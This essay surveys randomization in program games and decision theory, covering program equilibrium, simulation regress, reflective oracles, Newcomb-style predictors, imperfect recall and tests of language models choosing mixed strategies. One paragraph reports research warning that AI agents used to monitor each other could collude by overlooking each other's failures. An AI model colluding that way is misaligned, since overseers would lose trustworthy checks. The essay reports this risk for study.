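Game theorists study such agents with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before it picks an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In a version that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), each player either cooperates, which gives the other player 3, or defects, which gives itself 1.

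| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating, so ordinary players both defect and get 1 each. Tennenholtz's program compares its own text with the other player's program, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3, and a player who switches to a different program gets at most 1.

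Tennenholtz proved that programs that can read each other's code can sustain any payoffs the players could reach with independent mixed strategies, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it to. His programs can output probabilities, and the actions are drawn after the programs have run. Two programs playing matching pennies can therefore read each other in full and still break even on average.

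Comparing program texts is a fragile way to cooperate. Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. A harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", would have the same effect.

### Why simulation goes in circles

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. The obvious design simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. This works if only one player uses it, but two such programs will simulate each other forever.

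In the prisoner's dilemma, the endless chain has consistent answers, since each program would be copying the other correctly if both cooperated or if both defected. Matching pennies has no consistent answer if both programs are deterministic. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, considered two such programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's code. Suppose each predicts the other correctly and plays a best response. If the agent, which wants a mismatch, plays heads, the predictor foresees this and plays heads too. But the agent foresees that and plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it plays heads. Starting from tails also leads to a contradiction, so at least one of the programs must predict wrongly, fail to play a best response or never finish.

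### Stopping the chain with a biased coin

For the prisoner's dilemma, *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a simple fix. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against this same program and copies the opponent's simulated move. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

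Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chance that the chain continues past k runs is 0.95^k. That is 36% for 20 runs and 0.6% for 100, and it approaches zero as k grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of runs, counting the original program, is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

or 20 when ε is 0.05.

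The last program in the chain cooperates outright. Each earlier program copies the one it called, so both players always cooperate. The coin affects how long the calculation takes but not the result, so knowing the random numbers in advance wouldn't help anyone predict the players' actions. Oesterheld told Filan that a clever compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, could skip the simulations and replace the whole program with "cooperate" in this match.

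Against a program that always defects, the grounded program, as we can call Oesterheld's design, cooperates 5% of the time and defects 95% of the time. It earns 0.95 on average, and the defector earns 1.15. More generally, an opponent that defects with probability d, independently in the simulation and in the real game, earns

3(1 − (1 − ε)d) + d = 3 − d(2 − 3ε).

Defecting therefore doesn't pay as long as ε is below 2/3. A smaller ε gives defectors less but makes the program slower:

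| ε | Average runs against itself | Chance of more than 100 runs | What a constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | Almost 0 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.03 |

Cooperation can fail when simulation is too slow. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent under a time limit and defects if time runs out. It would cooperate with the grounded program if the simulation finished, but it may run out of time first.

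The grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when defecting would earn 4. Oesterheld gave Filan a reason to be careful about exploiting such an opponent. The opponent's author may have drawn it at random from a list that starts with this program, where each later program simulates how yours treats the one before it and cooperates only if yours cooperates in that simulation. Your program can't distinguish the real game from one of those simulations.

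Programs can also avoid an endless loop of simulation without using randomness. Some search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and Oesterheld says they cooperate with the grounded program too. But it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, even though anyone with a copy can run it.

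### What the coin does in matching pennies

Suppose the agent and the predictor adapt the grounded program to matching pennies. Each plays heads outright with probability 0.05. Otherwise, the predictor copies the move it sees in its simulation of the agent, and the agent plays the opposite of the move it sees in its simulation of the predictor. If the agent plays heads with probability p and the predictor with probability q, then

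q = 0.05 + 0.95p

p = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − q).

The solution is p ≈ 0.501 and q ≈ 0.526, and both approach one half as ε shrinks.

The coin again stops the chain, but the length of the chain now determines the move. The agent plays heads if its own coin stops the chain at once, tails if the chain stops after one or two simulations, heads after three or four, and so on. A predictor who knew the coin's results could count the simulations and win every round. The agent therefore needs to keep those results secret when the players' interests conflict, but not when both gain from cooperating.

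### Shared random numbers

The grounded program can run forever if it has to simulate two opponents. With ε = 0.05, each run starts an average of 1.9 new ones, so the simulations multiply faster than they end. The chance that they all eventually finish is ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer fix this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program looks for the first number below a threshold ε. If that is the fifth number, the program simulates all the players with the first number deleted, then with the first two deleted, and so on up to the first four. The simulated programs run the same procedure on their shorter lists, so every branch stops at the same number. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and if the programs store and reuse the results, the average running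 time is finite. Without storage, it is infinite when ε is small, even though the programs are certain to halt.

The simulations then look like the earlier rounds of a repeated game in which only the last round counts. A program can respond to the whole imagined history, so it can punish a player who deviated several rounds ago. Cooper and colleagues prove that with shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach, even by correlating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it down to. (Many poor outcomes meet this condition too. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems for that reason.)

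Every program can see the shared numbers, so a program can't use them to hide its moves. Even so, an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does worse on average if it defects whenever the first number is below 0.05, which is when the grounded program cooperates without checking. The opponent gets 4 instead of 3 in those 5% of games. But in another 4.75% of games, only the second number is low enough to stop the chain of simulations. The grounded program then simulates the opponent with the first number deleted. The simulated opponent sees a list that starts below 0.05 and defects, so the grounded program defects too. The real opponent cooperates in these games and gets 0 instead of 3, which brings its average down to 2.91.

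Private randomness interferes with this scheme. Programs in Cooper and colleagues' construction can tell when a simulated player has used private random numbers, and may punish that player. Oesterheld discussed with Filan what this would mean for a player who has to choose a password. If the player must use the shared random numbers, everyone else can work out the password, and only the threat of punishment keeps them from using it.

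### Private random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own in its simulations. The simulations show what another player would do with those numbers, but the real player will use different ones.

Another of Cooper and colleagues' examples shows why that matters. Alice has 3 and can keep it or send it to Bob's robot, which doubles it. The robot can then keep all 6 or return 4. If she sends the money and the robot is fair, she gets 4 and Bob gets 2. Suppose Alice's program simulates the robot once and sends the money if the simulated robot is fair. A robot that is greedy with probability g then earns Bob

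(1 − g)(2 + 4g)

on average. At g = 1/4, this is 2.25, so Bob does better with a robot that sometimes cheats. Three times out of four, Alice's simulation shows a fair robot, and she can't tell whether it is always fair or she was lucky. If she instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, Bob earns (1 − g)²(2 + 4g). This is only 1.69 at g = 1/4 and is highest when the robot never cheats.

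Two runs are possible here because Bob's robot doesn't simulate Alice. If it did, the calls could multiply again.

When there are three or more players, they also have to coordinate punishment. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone runs off with 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer can't stop a thief.

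Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases this on a private number chosen so that, within any one program's simulations, the pirate either defects in every round or cooperates in every round. Each of the other two programs sees her defect with probability 3/4 and then hires a lawyer. But the two see different simulations, so both hire lawyers in only 9/16 of games, whether or not she is really defecting. When she defects, she averages

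9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 14 ≈ 11.19,

and when she cooperates, she averages 9.44. Overall she gets 10.75, more than the 10 she would get by always cooperating. If the others punish her by defecting instead, she still gets 10.66. With shared numbers, the others would both hire lawyers in almost exactly the games in which she defects, and her average would be about 9.25.

Oesterheld described the confusion to Filan. In one program's simulations, two players have caught Alice cheating and are punishing her together, while in the other program's simulations, everyone is cooperating. In the real game, the first program then punishes Alice alone, and an outsider might mistake the punishment for an unprovoked attack.

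Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only through simulation cannot get these pirates to cooperate fully with private random numbers, under mild conditions that rule out tricks such as refusing to halt. Programs that compare texts could, because they detect a changed program every time. Private numbers are enough if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because punishments then don't need to happen at the same time to be effective. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma above, where each player's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff. It is still not known exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain with private numbers.

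### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve the paradox in matching pennies with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. A program can query it about whether some program M outputs 1 with a probability above p, even if M also queries the oracle. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p, returns no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

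Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle handles all such questions consistently.

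To play matching pennies, an agent uses the oracle to find out which action has the higher expected payoff. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let q be the probability that the predictor plays heads. The agent then expects 1 − q from heads and q from tails. It asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

((1 − q) − q + 1)/2 = 1 − q,

and plays heads if the oracle says that this is above one half. The predictor's own question is about a program that outputs 1 with probability p, the chance that the agent plays heads. The oracle must therefore send the agent to heads when q is below one half and the predictor to heads when p is above it. The only consistent solution is p = q = 1/2, with the oracle answering both players at random.

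Agents that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Pick-a-Hand, the oracle would make the agent use its left hand two-thirds of the time. This gives a new answer to the indifference objection. The agent has no reason to prefer those odds, but with any other odds, the oracle would give a player a false answer.

The oracle draws a new answer for every call, so the predictor can ask about the agent and learn the agent's probabilities, but not the answer the agent will get.

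These agents both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even though they predict each other accurately, because each holds the other's behaviour fixed when comparing its own actions. Real agents have no such oracle. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually converge, but assuming that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

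### Language models that read each other's strategies

In practice, agents will rarely see each other's full code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this partial transparency by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The model reduces to an ordinary program game when the distribution puts all its weight on the opponent's true program, and to the original game when the distribution is the same for every opponent, because reading it is then useless.

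In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a model of evolution where successful programs become more common. A rough calculation with the payoffs above suggests why. If a program recognizes a defector with probability t and then defects too, the defector gets 4 − 3t on average, which is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation when t is above 1/3.

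Duclaux and colleagues think this cooperation could be dangerous. AI developers may use one agent to check another, and the two could collude by overlooking each other's failures. Designers may therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other. The programs in this work search for proofs, partly because simple mutual simulation can go on forever.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written as short documents in plain English instead of code. In each round, the dictator has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or takes everything. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and applies the dictator's. Glass wrote up nine strategies and had the model judge all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. Each additional unit adds less to a player's payoff, so a player gains about five times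 as much from receiving a share as it loses from giving one. The table shows the top three strategies and the bottom two.

| Strategy | What it does as dictator | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Shares if the other player would share with it | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Shares with cooperators, except those that are too generous to takers | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treats others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
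| Generous | Always shares | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always takes | 40.43 |

Selfish did worst because every strategy except Generous refused to share with it. The other judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Opus on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

When Mirror meets Mirror, the regress returns. Both sharing and both taking are consistent with the two documents, and further reasoning cannot decide between them. All three models chose sharing without flipping a coin. Glass attributes this to the judge, since nothing in Mirror's text favors that outcome. Two agents whose judges leaned toward taking would take from each other under the same rules. Chivalry avoids the problem by asking how the other player would treat somebody who always shares, so the reasoning stops after one step.

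This kind of analysis has been much harder for programs. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

A judge can settle Mirror's regress because there is a consistent outcome to choose. If one document told its player to match the other player's coin and the other document told its player to mismatch, no fixed pair of moves would satisfy both, so the judge would have to draw the moves at random.

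## Does randomizing help against a predictor that foresees the agent's reasoning?

In the games so far, the other side had its own goals and chose its best response. A predictor can also follow a fixed rule, such as leaving money only for agents it expects to behave in a certain way. The agent then faces a decision problem instead of a game. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do when its choice is evidence of what was predicted but can't change the prediction.

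### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) retells an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death wrote one of the two cities in an appointment book, based on a highly reliable prediction. The man will die only if he is in that city.

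If he chooses a city by reasoning, the book almost certainly lists that city, and his chance of survival is close to zero. If he chooses by flipping a fair coin, and Death couldn't foresee how it would land, he has an even chance of surviving, whichever city is in the book.

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats the story as a zero-sum game, with a payoff of −100 for meeting Death and 0 for a reprieve. He assumes that Death can foresee the man's probabilities but not the result of the random draw. An even mix then guarantees an average of −50, while choosing either city outright gives about −100. If the man's mother lives in Damascus and staying there is worth an extra 5 to him, the even mix is still best, at −47.5, because Death will wait in whichever city the man is more likely to choose.

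### Can causal decision theory recommend the coin?

Evidential decision theory values each action by the payoff the agent should expect, given that it has taken that action. It clearly favors the coin. Causal decision theory counts only what an action would bring about and holds fixed everything the action can't affect, including the entry in Death's book.

Suppose the man values his life at $1,000, and let d be the probability he assigns to Damascus being in the book. According to causal decision theory, the options are worth

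stay: 1,000(1 − d)

leave: 1,000d

toss the coin: 500.

The first two always add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is worth 500 or more. The coin is therefore never better than both cities, which is the same Bayesian argument against randomizing.

But d changes as the man deliberates. If he starts to lean towards Damascus, he gains evidence that Death will be there, so Aleppo looks better, and the reverse happens if he then leans towards Aleppo. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's models of deliberation, he ends up exactly undecided. Harper argues that such a man has turned himself into a chance device, so he can carry out the even mix without a coin.

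On this basis, Harper recommends choosing only among ratifiable actions. An action is ratifiable if no alternative looks better on the assumption that the agent will take it. In Damascus, going to either city for certain is not ratifiable, but the even mix is, so Harper's rule makes causal decision theory agree with game theory here.

### Paying for the coin

In Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014), a merchant charges a small fee for the coin. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) sets the fee at $1. Causal decision theory then values buying the coin at 499 and going to at least one of the cities at 500 or more, so it never recommends buying. But if Death can predict everything except how the coin lands, a man who buys it survives half the time, while one who doesn't is sure to die.

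A blog post with nearly the same title as Ahmed's *Dicing with death* defends causal decision theory. Someone who can't decide between two cities still ends up in one of them, so something other than deliberation must break the tie. According to the post, the result depends on whether Death can foresee the tie-break. The table gives the average payoffs if survival is worth 10 and death 0, assuming for now that a follower of causal decision theory stays undecided.

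| What Death can foresee | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

An AI agent that breaks ties in alphabetical order is in one of the last two rows, because any copy of its program will break them the same way. If it breaks ties with physical random bits, it can already randomize for free and doesn't need the merchant's coin.

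When Death can foresee only the tie-break, the post concludes that causal decision theory doesn't recommend staying undecided. An undecided man knows he will die, so any definite choice looks better to him. But a man who is sure he will buy the coin thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would rather go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. This means no choice is stable. To make this seem less strange, the post replaces the fee with the loss of both arms. A man who was confident he would give up his arms for the coin could then see a fair chance of surviving with them intact by refusing it. The post admits that the result is awkward. It suggests that the theory may give no recommendation here, or that it could rank the unstable choices, in which case buying the coin comes first.

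Lu objects in *On Dicing with Death* that the story is incomplete until it explains how Death can foresee everything except the coin, and that the case for buying the coin looks weaker once that is explained. With software, the explanation is simply that the predictor has a copy of the agent's program but not its random numbers.

Soares and Levinstein use the paid coin to argue for functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere that procedure runs. Death predicts the man by running something very close to the man's procedure. If the procedure's output were "stay", Death would be in Damascus, and if it were "leave", Death would be in Aleppo, so both choices are worth nothing, while buying the coin is worth 499. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that their theory needs an account of what would be true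 if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give, and nobody has a complete one.

Developers can avoid this dispute because their choices cause the prediction. Even under causal decision theory, they should design the agent to buy the coin.

### When no choice is stable

*A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) proves that a ratifiable choice exists if two conditions hold. First, randomizing must carry no penalty. Second, randomizing must provide no evidence of its own, so that the evidence from choosing a mix is the weighted average of the evidence from choosing each action. The proof closely follows the one for the existence of Nash equilibrium.

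The merchant's fee violates the first condition. Halpern illustrates the second condition with a red box and a blue box. A very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in whichever box it expects the agent to leave. Neither box is ratifiable, because if the agent settles on one, the money is probably in the other, but an even mix is ratifiable. Now suppose the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomize. Then nothing is ratifiable, because an agent that has settled on a mix would rather take the red box outright. The agent could still do well by committing itself to take the red box 99% of the time, which would earn it $990 on average if the predictor is right.

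Harper calls cases without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for causal decision theory to make no recommendation in them. Halpern replies that penalizing randomization isn't so strange, since randomizing takes mental effort. He thinks the agent should do what causal decision theory recommends, even if it later regrets the choice.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

The man in Damascus can't avoid his appointment, but *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a buyer can refuse. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

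Whichever box the buyer takes, it contains money with a probability of only 25%. His average result is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25,

so he loses 25 cents. Evidential decision theory tells him to buy nothing.

Under causal decision theory, the buyer should pay for a box. Let p₀ be the probability he assigns to the seller having predicted no purchase, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he assigns to the seller having predicted the first and second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50 and costs $1, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents. As soon as he has paid, he realizes that the box he chose is probably empty.

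Now suppose he picks a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't foresee. At least one box contains $3, and the coin finds it at least half the time, so he gains an average of at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50.

If the seller can't foresee the coin toss, tossing a coin turns the buyer's average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 50 cents. But the seller might foresee the toss in a fraction f of sales and leave the box the buyer will take empty. If he fills one box without knowing the buyer's choice in the remaining sales, the buyer gains 1.5(1 − f) − 1 dollars on average, which is positive only if f is below 1/3. When f is 1/2, the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time, and the buyer again loses 25 cents on average.

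A buyer can lose money even if they are only slightly predictable. A seller who is right 51% of the time could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows causal decision theory would still value one of them at $1.01 or more, but would find money only 49% of the time and lose about a cent on average. A deterministic program whose code the seller can read would lose the full dollar.

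Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the offer so that a buyer who follows causal decision theory is certain to lose money. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who knows that he will follow causal decision theory on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents then, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A buyer who will choose by flipping an unpredictable coin on Tuesday expects to gain from the sale, so he has no reason to pay to cancel it.

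### A seller who punishes randomizing

The seller may be able to predict that the buyer will toss a coin even if she can't predict how it will land. Suppose she leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects a toss. A buyer who tosses the coin then loses his dollar if she is right, so he should buy nothing. Causal decision theory may also imply that he should buy nothing, because a buyer who thinks she expects a toss will think both boxes are empty.

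Oesterheld and Conitzer found a version in which being able to randomize doesn't help the buyer. The seller fills the boxes as before, but removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so causal decision theory advises against it. The buyer picks a box without tossing the coin and again loses 25 cents on average.

They also consider changing the theory so that a cautious buyer uses several probability estimates and judges each purchase by the least favorable one. Each box is probably empty according to one of the estimates, so he would decline both. This protects him without randomizing.

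### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take just the opaque box or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates that evidential decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

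Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will randomize. Such an agent gets $1,000 if it ends up taking both boxes and nothing if it takes only the opaque one. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms.

Without Nozick's stipulation, the value of randomizing depends on how the predictor treats a mix. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent with its own random numbers, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The million is there with probability p, and the agent adds the $1,000 with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets

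1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

The agent's average payoff rises steadily with p, so the agent should always take one box. The average is the same against a predictor that foresees the draw, because the agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it draws one box and $1,000 whenever it draws two. The range of possible payoffs is wider against the independent copy, where an agent with p = 1/2 could also get nothing or $1,001,000.

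If the predictor instead works out p and fills the box whenever it is above one half, an agent with p = 0.51 gets

1,000,000 + 1,000 × 0.49 = 1,000,490.

The agent can get closer to 1,000,500 by moving p closer to one half, much as Bob lowered his robot's cooperation to the minimum Alice would accept.

| How the predictor fills the opaque box | Best chance of taking one box | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
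| It foresees the draw | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| It runs one independent copy | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| It follows the majority of three independent copies | 0.99983 | $1,000,000.08 |
| It fills the box if p is above one half | Just above 0.5 | Almost $1,000,500 |
| It leaves the box empty if the agent randomizes | 1 | $1,000,000 |

An agent that relies on the one-half threshold has to follow its draw. Neal gives the example of a participant who decides to take one box with probability 0.8 and knows that the predictor can detect this. The participant can deduce that the million is already in the box, so if the draw comes up "one box", taking both would add $1,000. But if the participant would take both in that case, the real probability of taking one box is zero, and an accurate predictor will have left the box empty.

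Neal describes a different kind of predictor, which knows only the past. It sorts people into categories, such as those with a college education and high blood pressure, and predicts that each person will do what most others in their category have done. If this predictor fills the box with probability b, the agent gets an average of 1,000,000b + 1,000(1 − p). Neal recommends always taking both boxes, because the agent's choice doesn't affect b. A follower of evidential decision theory would take one, because that choice suggests that others in the same category did too, but would also have no reason to randomize.

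### An agent that may be the simulation

Neal argues that a predictor could be almost perfectly accurate only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. The participant then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. With one simulation, the two possibilities are equally likely.

This changes what causal decision theory recommends. If the participant is real, taking one box loses $1,000. If the participant is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in the real box. The average gain from taking one box is therefore

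½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500.

Neal assumes the simulated participant wants the real one to do well. A simulated participant who didn't want this would have no reason to care what went into the box.

When the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, a little randomness helps. Let q be the probability that at least two of them take one box:

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real participant gets 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p) on average, which is a million if p is 1. Lowering p slightly gives the real participant a small chance of the extra $1,000. The million is at risk only if at least two simulations take both boxes, which is far less likely than one doing so. The best p is about 0.99983, so the participant takes both boxes about once in 6,000 times and gains an average of eight cents more than by always taking one box.

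The gain is larger if the transparent box contains more. With $100,000 in it, the best p is about 0.983, and the average gain over always taking one box is $843. Running more simulations also increases the gain, because the majority then indicates more reliably whether p is above one half. With 10,000 simulations and the original amounts, a participant who takes one box 53% of the time would get about $1,000,470 on average.

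The participant has no incentive to change these odds. With three simulations, there is a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being simulated. A simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − ¼ × 1,000.

The advantage of taking one box is zero at the best p. It would be negative if the participant took one box more often and positive if they did so less often, so either change would correct itself.

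Neal's analysis is about people, and he doesn't assume that an AI should make the same choice. He points out that a predictor could copy a digital agent exactly, and could predict it perfectly if the agent's surroundings were also digital. If the copy includes the agent's random numbers, extra simulations add nothing, because they all draw the same numbers.

### The absent-minded driver

An agent can benefit from randomizing even if nobody is trying to predict it. In 1997, Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a driver heading home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to stay at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

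A pure plan must give the same instruction at both exits. If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, and reaches the motel if he continues twice, so his average payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver gains a third over the best pure plan.

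He has to randomize again at each exit. If he tosses a coin before setting off and follows the result at both exits, he either always exits or always continues, and gets no more than 1. An AI agent with deterministic inference and a fixed seed would have the same problem, since identical prompts would produce identical draws. It would need a separate random number for each decision.

The new draws help because p enters the payoff twice and the value of exiting depends on what the driver did before. This makes the payoff formula a curve, which can peak at a p between 0 and 1. In Newcomb's problem with one simulation, the agent also chooses twice, but the simulated and real choices add separate amounts to the payoff. The formula is then a straight line, so the best p is 0 or 1. Death in Damascus has a curve similar to the driver's if Death runs one independent copy of the man and waits where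 the copy goes. The man survives with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at one half.

### Why memory matters

The driver illustrates Icard's point that randomizing can strictly help an agent with limited memory. The Bayesian argument fails here because randomizing afresh at each exit is worth more than the weighted average of always continuing and always exiting. Always continuing is worth 1 and always exiting is worth 0, so their average with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 is 2/3. Randomizing at each exit with those same probabilities is worth 4/3.

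An agent with limited memory can't tell some situations apart, so a pure plan makes it act the same way in all of them. Making a new random draw each time lets it act differently, though it can't control which action it takes in which situation. With enough memory, it could choose the right action for each.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* shows how this depends on the amount of memory, with an example that works like a longer highway with three exits. The first two exits are worth 0, the third is worth 10, and missing all three is worth 1. The table shows the driver's best average payoff.

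| What the driver remembers | Best pure plan | Best plan with randomizing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.83 |
| Whether he has passed an exit | 1 | 2.78 |
| How many exits he has passed | 10 | 10 |

A driver with no memory should continue about 74% of the time. If he can remember whether he has passed an exit, he should always pass the first and then continue with probability 5/9. If he can count the exits, randomizing no longer helps.

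Developers may have good reasons to limit an AI agent's memory. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors. People may be unwilling to share their health records unless the system deletes what it learns about anyone it turns down. Similarly, an inventor who has to reveal an idea to get funding, but fears that the investor will steal it, could show it to an agent that forgets it.

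### Finding the right probabilities

An agent in the middle of such a problem can check whether it would gain by changing just its current choice, assuming that it follows its usual probabilities everywhere else. If it never would, its strategy is what researchers call a causal decision theory equilibrium. The two-exit driver's 2/3 passes this test. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of them. At the first, continuing is worth 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, and at the second it is worth 1. Weighting these by how often he reaches each exit gives

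continue: 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/3

exit: 0 + 2/3 × 4 = 8/3,

so he has no reason to change.

Every optimal strategy passes the test, but some bad strategies do too. Suppose a driver with no memory always takes the first exit on the road with three exits, and so gets nothing. If he continued just once, he would leave at the second exit and still get nothing. His strategy passes because no single change helps him, even though continuing 74% of the time would earn him 1.83.

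Finding even an approximately best strategy is NP-hard in general. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial program designed to guarantee the best answer failed on all but the tiny problems, so the researchers looked for strategies that pass the single-change test. A method called regret matching, which favors actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, was often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods. The strategies it found scored at least as well, and often better.

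## Can today's language models randomize?

To randomize well, an agent must choose the right probabilities and then act on them. Foster tested these two steps separately on six language models. He ran three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) on his own hardware, and used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash through their developers' paid services.

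### A game with a tempting prize

For the first step, he used a version of matching pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had tested on people in 2001. The row player wants to match, and the column player wants to mismatch. One of the row player's prizes, k, can be 2, 4 or 8.

| | Column player picks left | Column player picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player picks top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row player picks bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

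If the row player picks top with probability p, the column player expects 2 − p from left and 1 + p from right. These are equal at p = 1/2, whatever k is. If the column player picks left with probability q, the row player expects kq + 1 − q from top and 2 − q from bottom, which are equal at q = 1/k. Raising k, the row player's prize, should therefore change the column player's probabilities but leave the row player's at one half.

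Each model played both roles many times, always in a new conversation and against an unnamed "participant". The prompt didn't mention randomizing. The table shows what the models chose after reasoning step by step.

| | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
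| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9% | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
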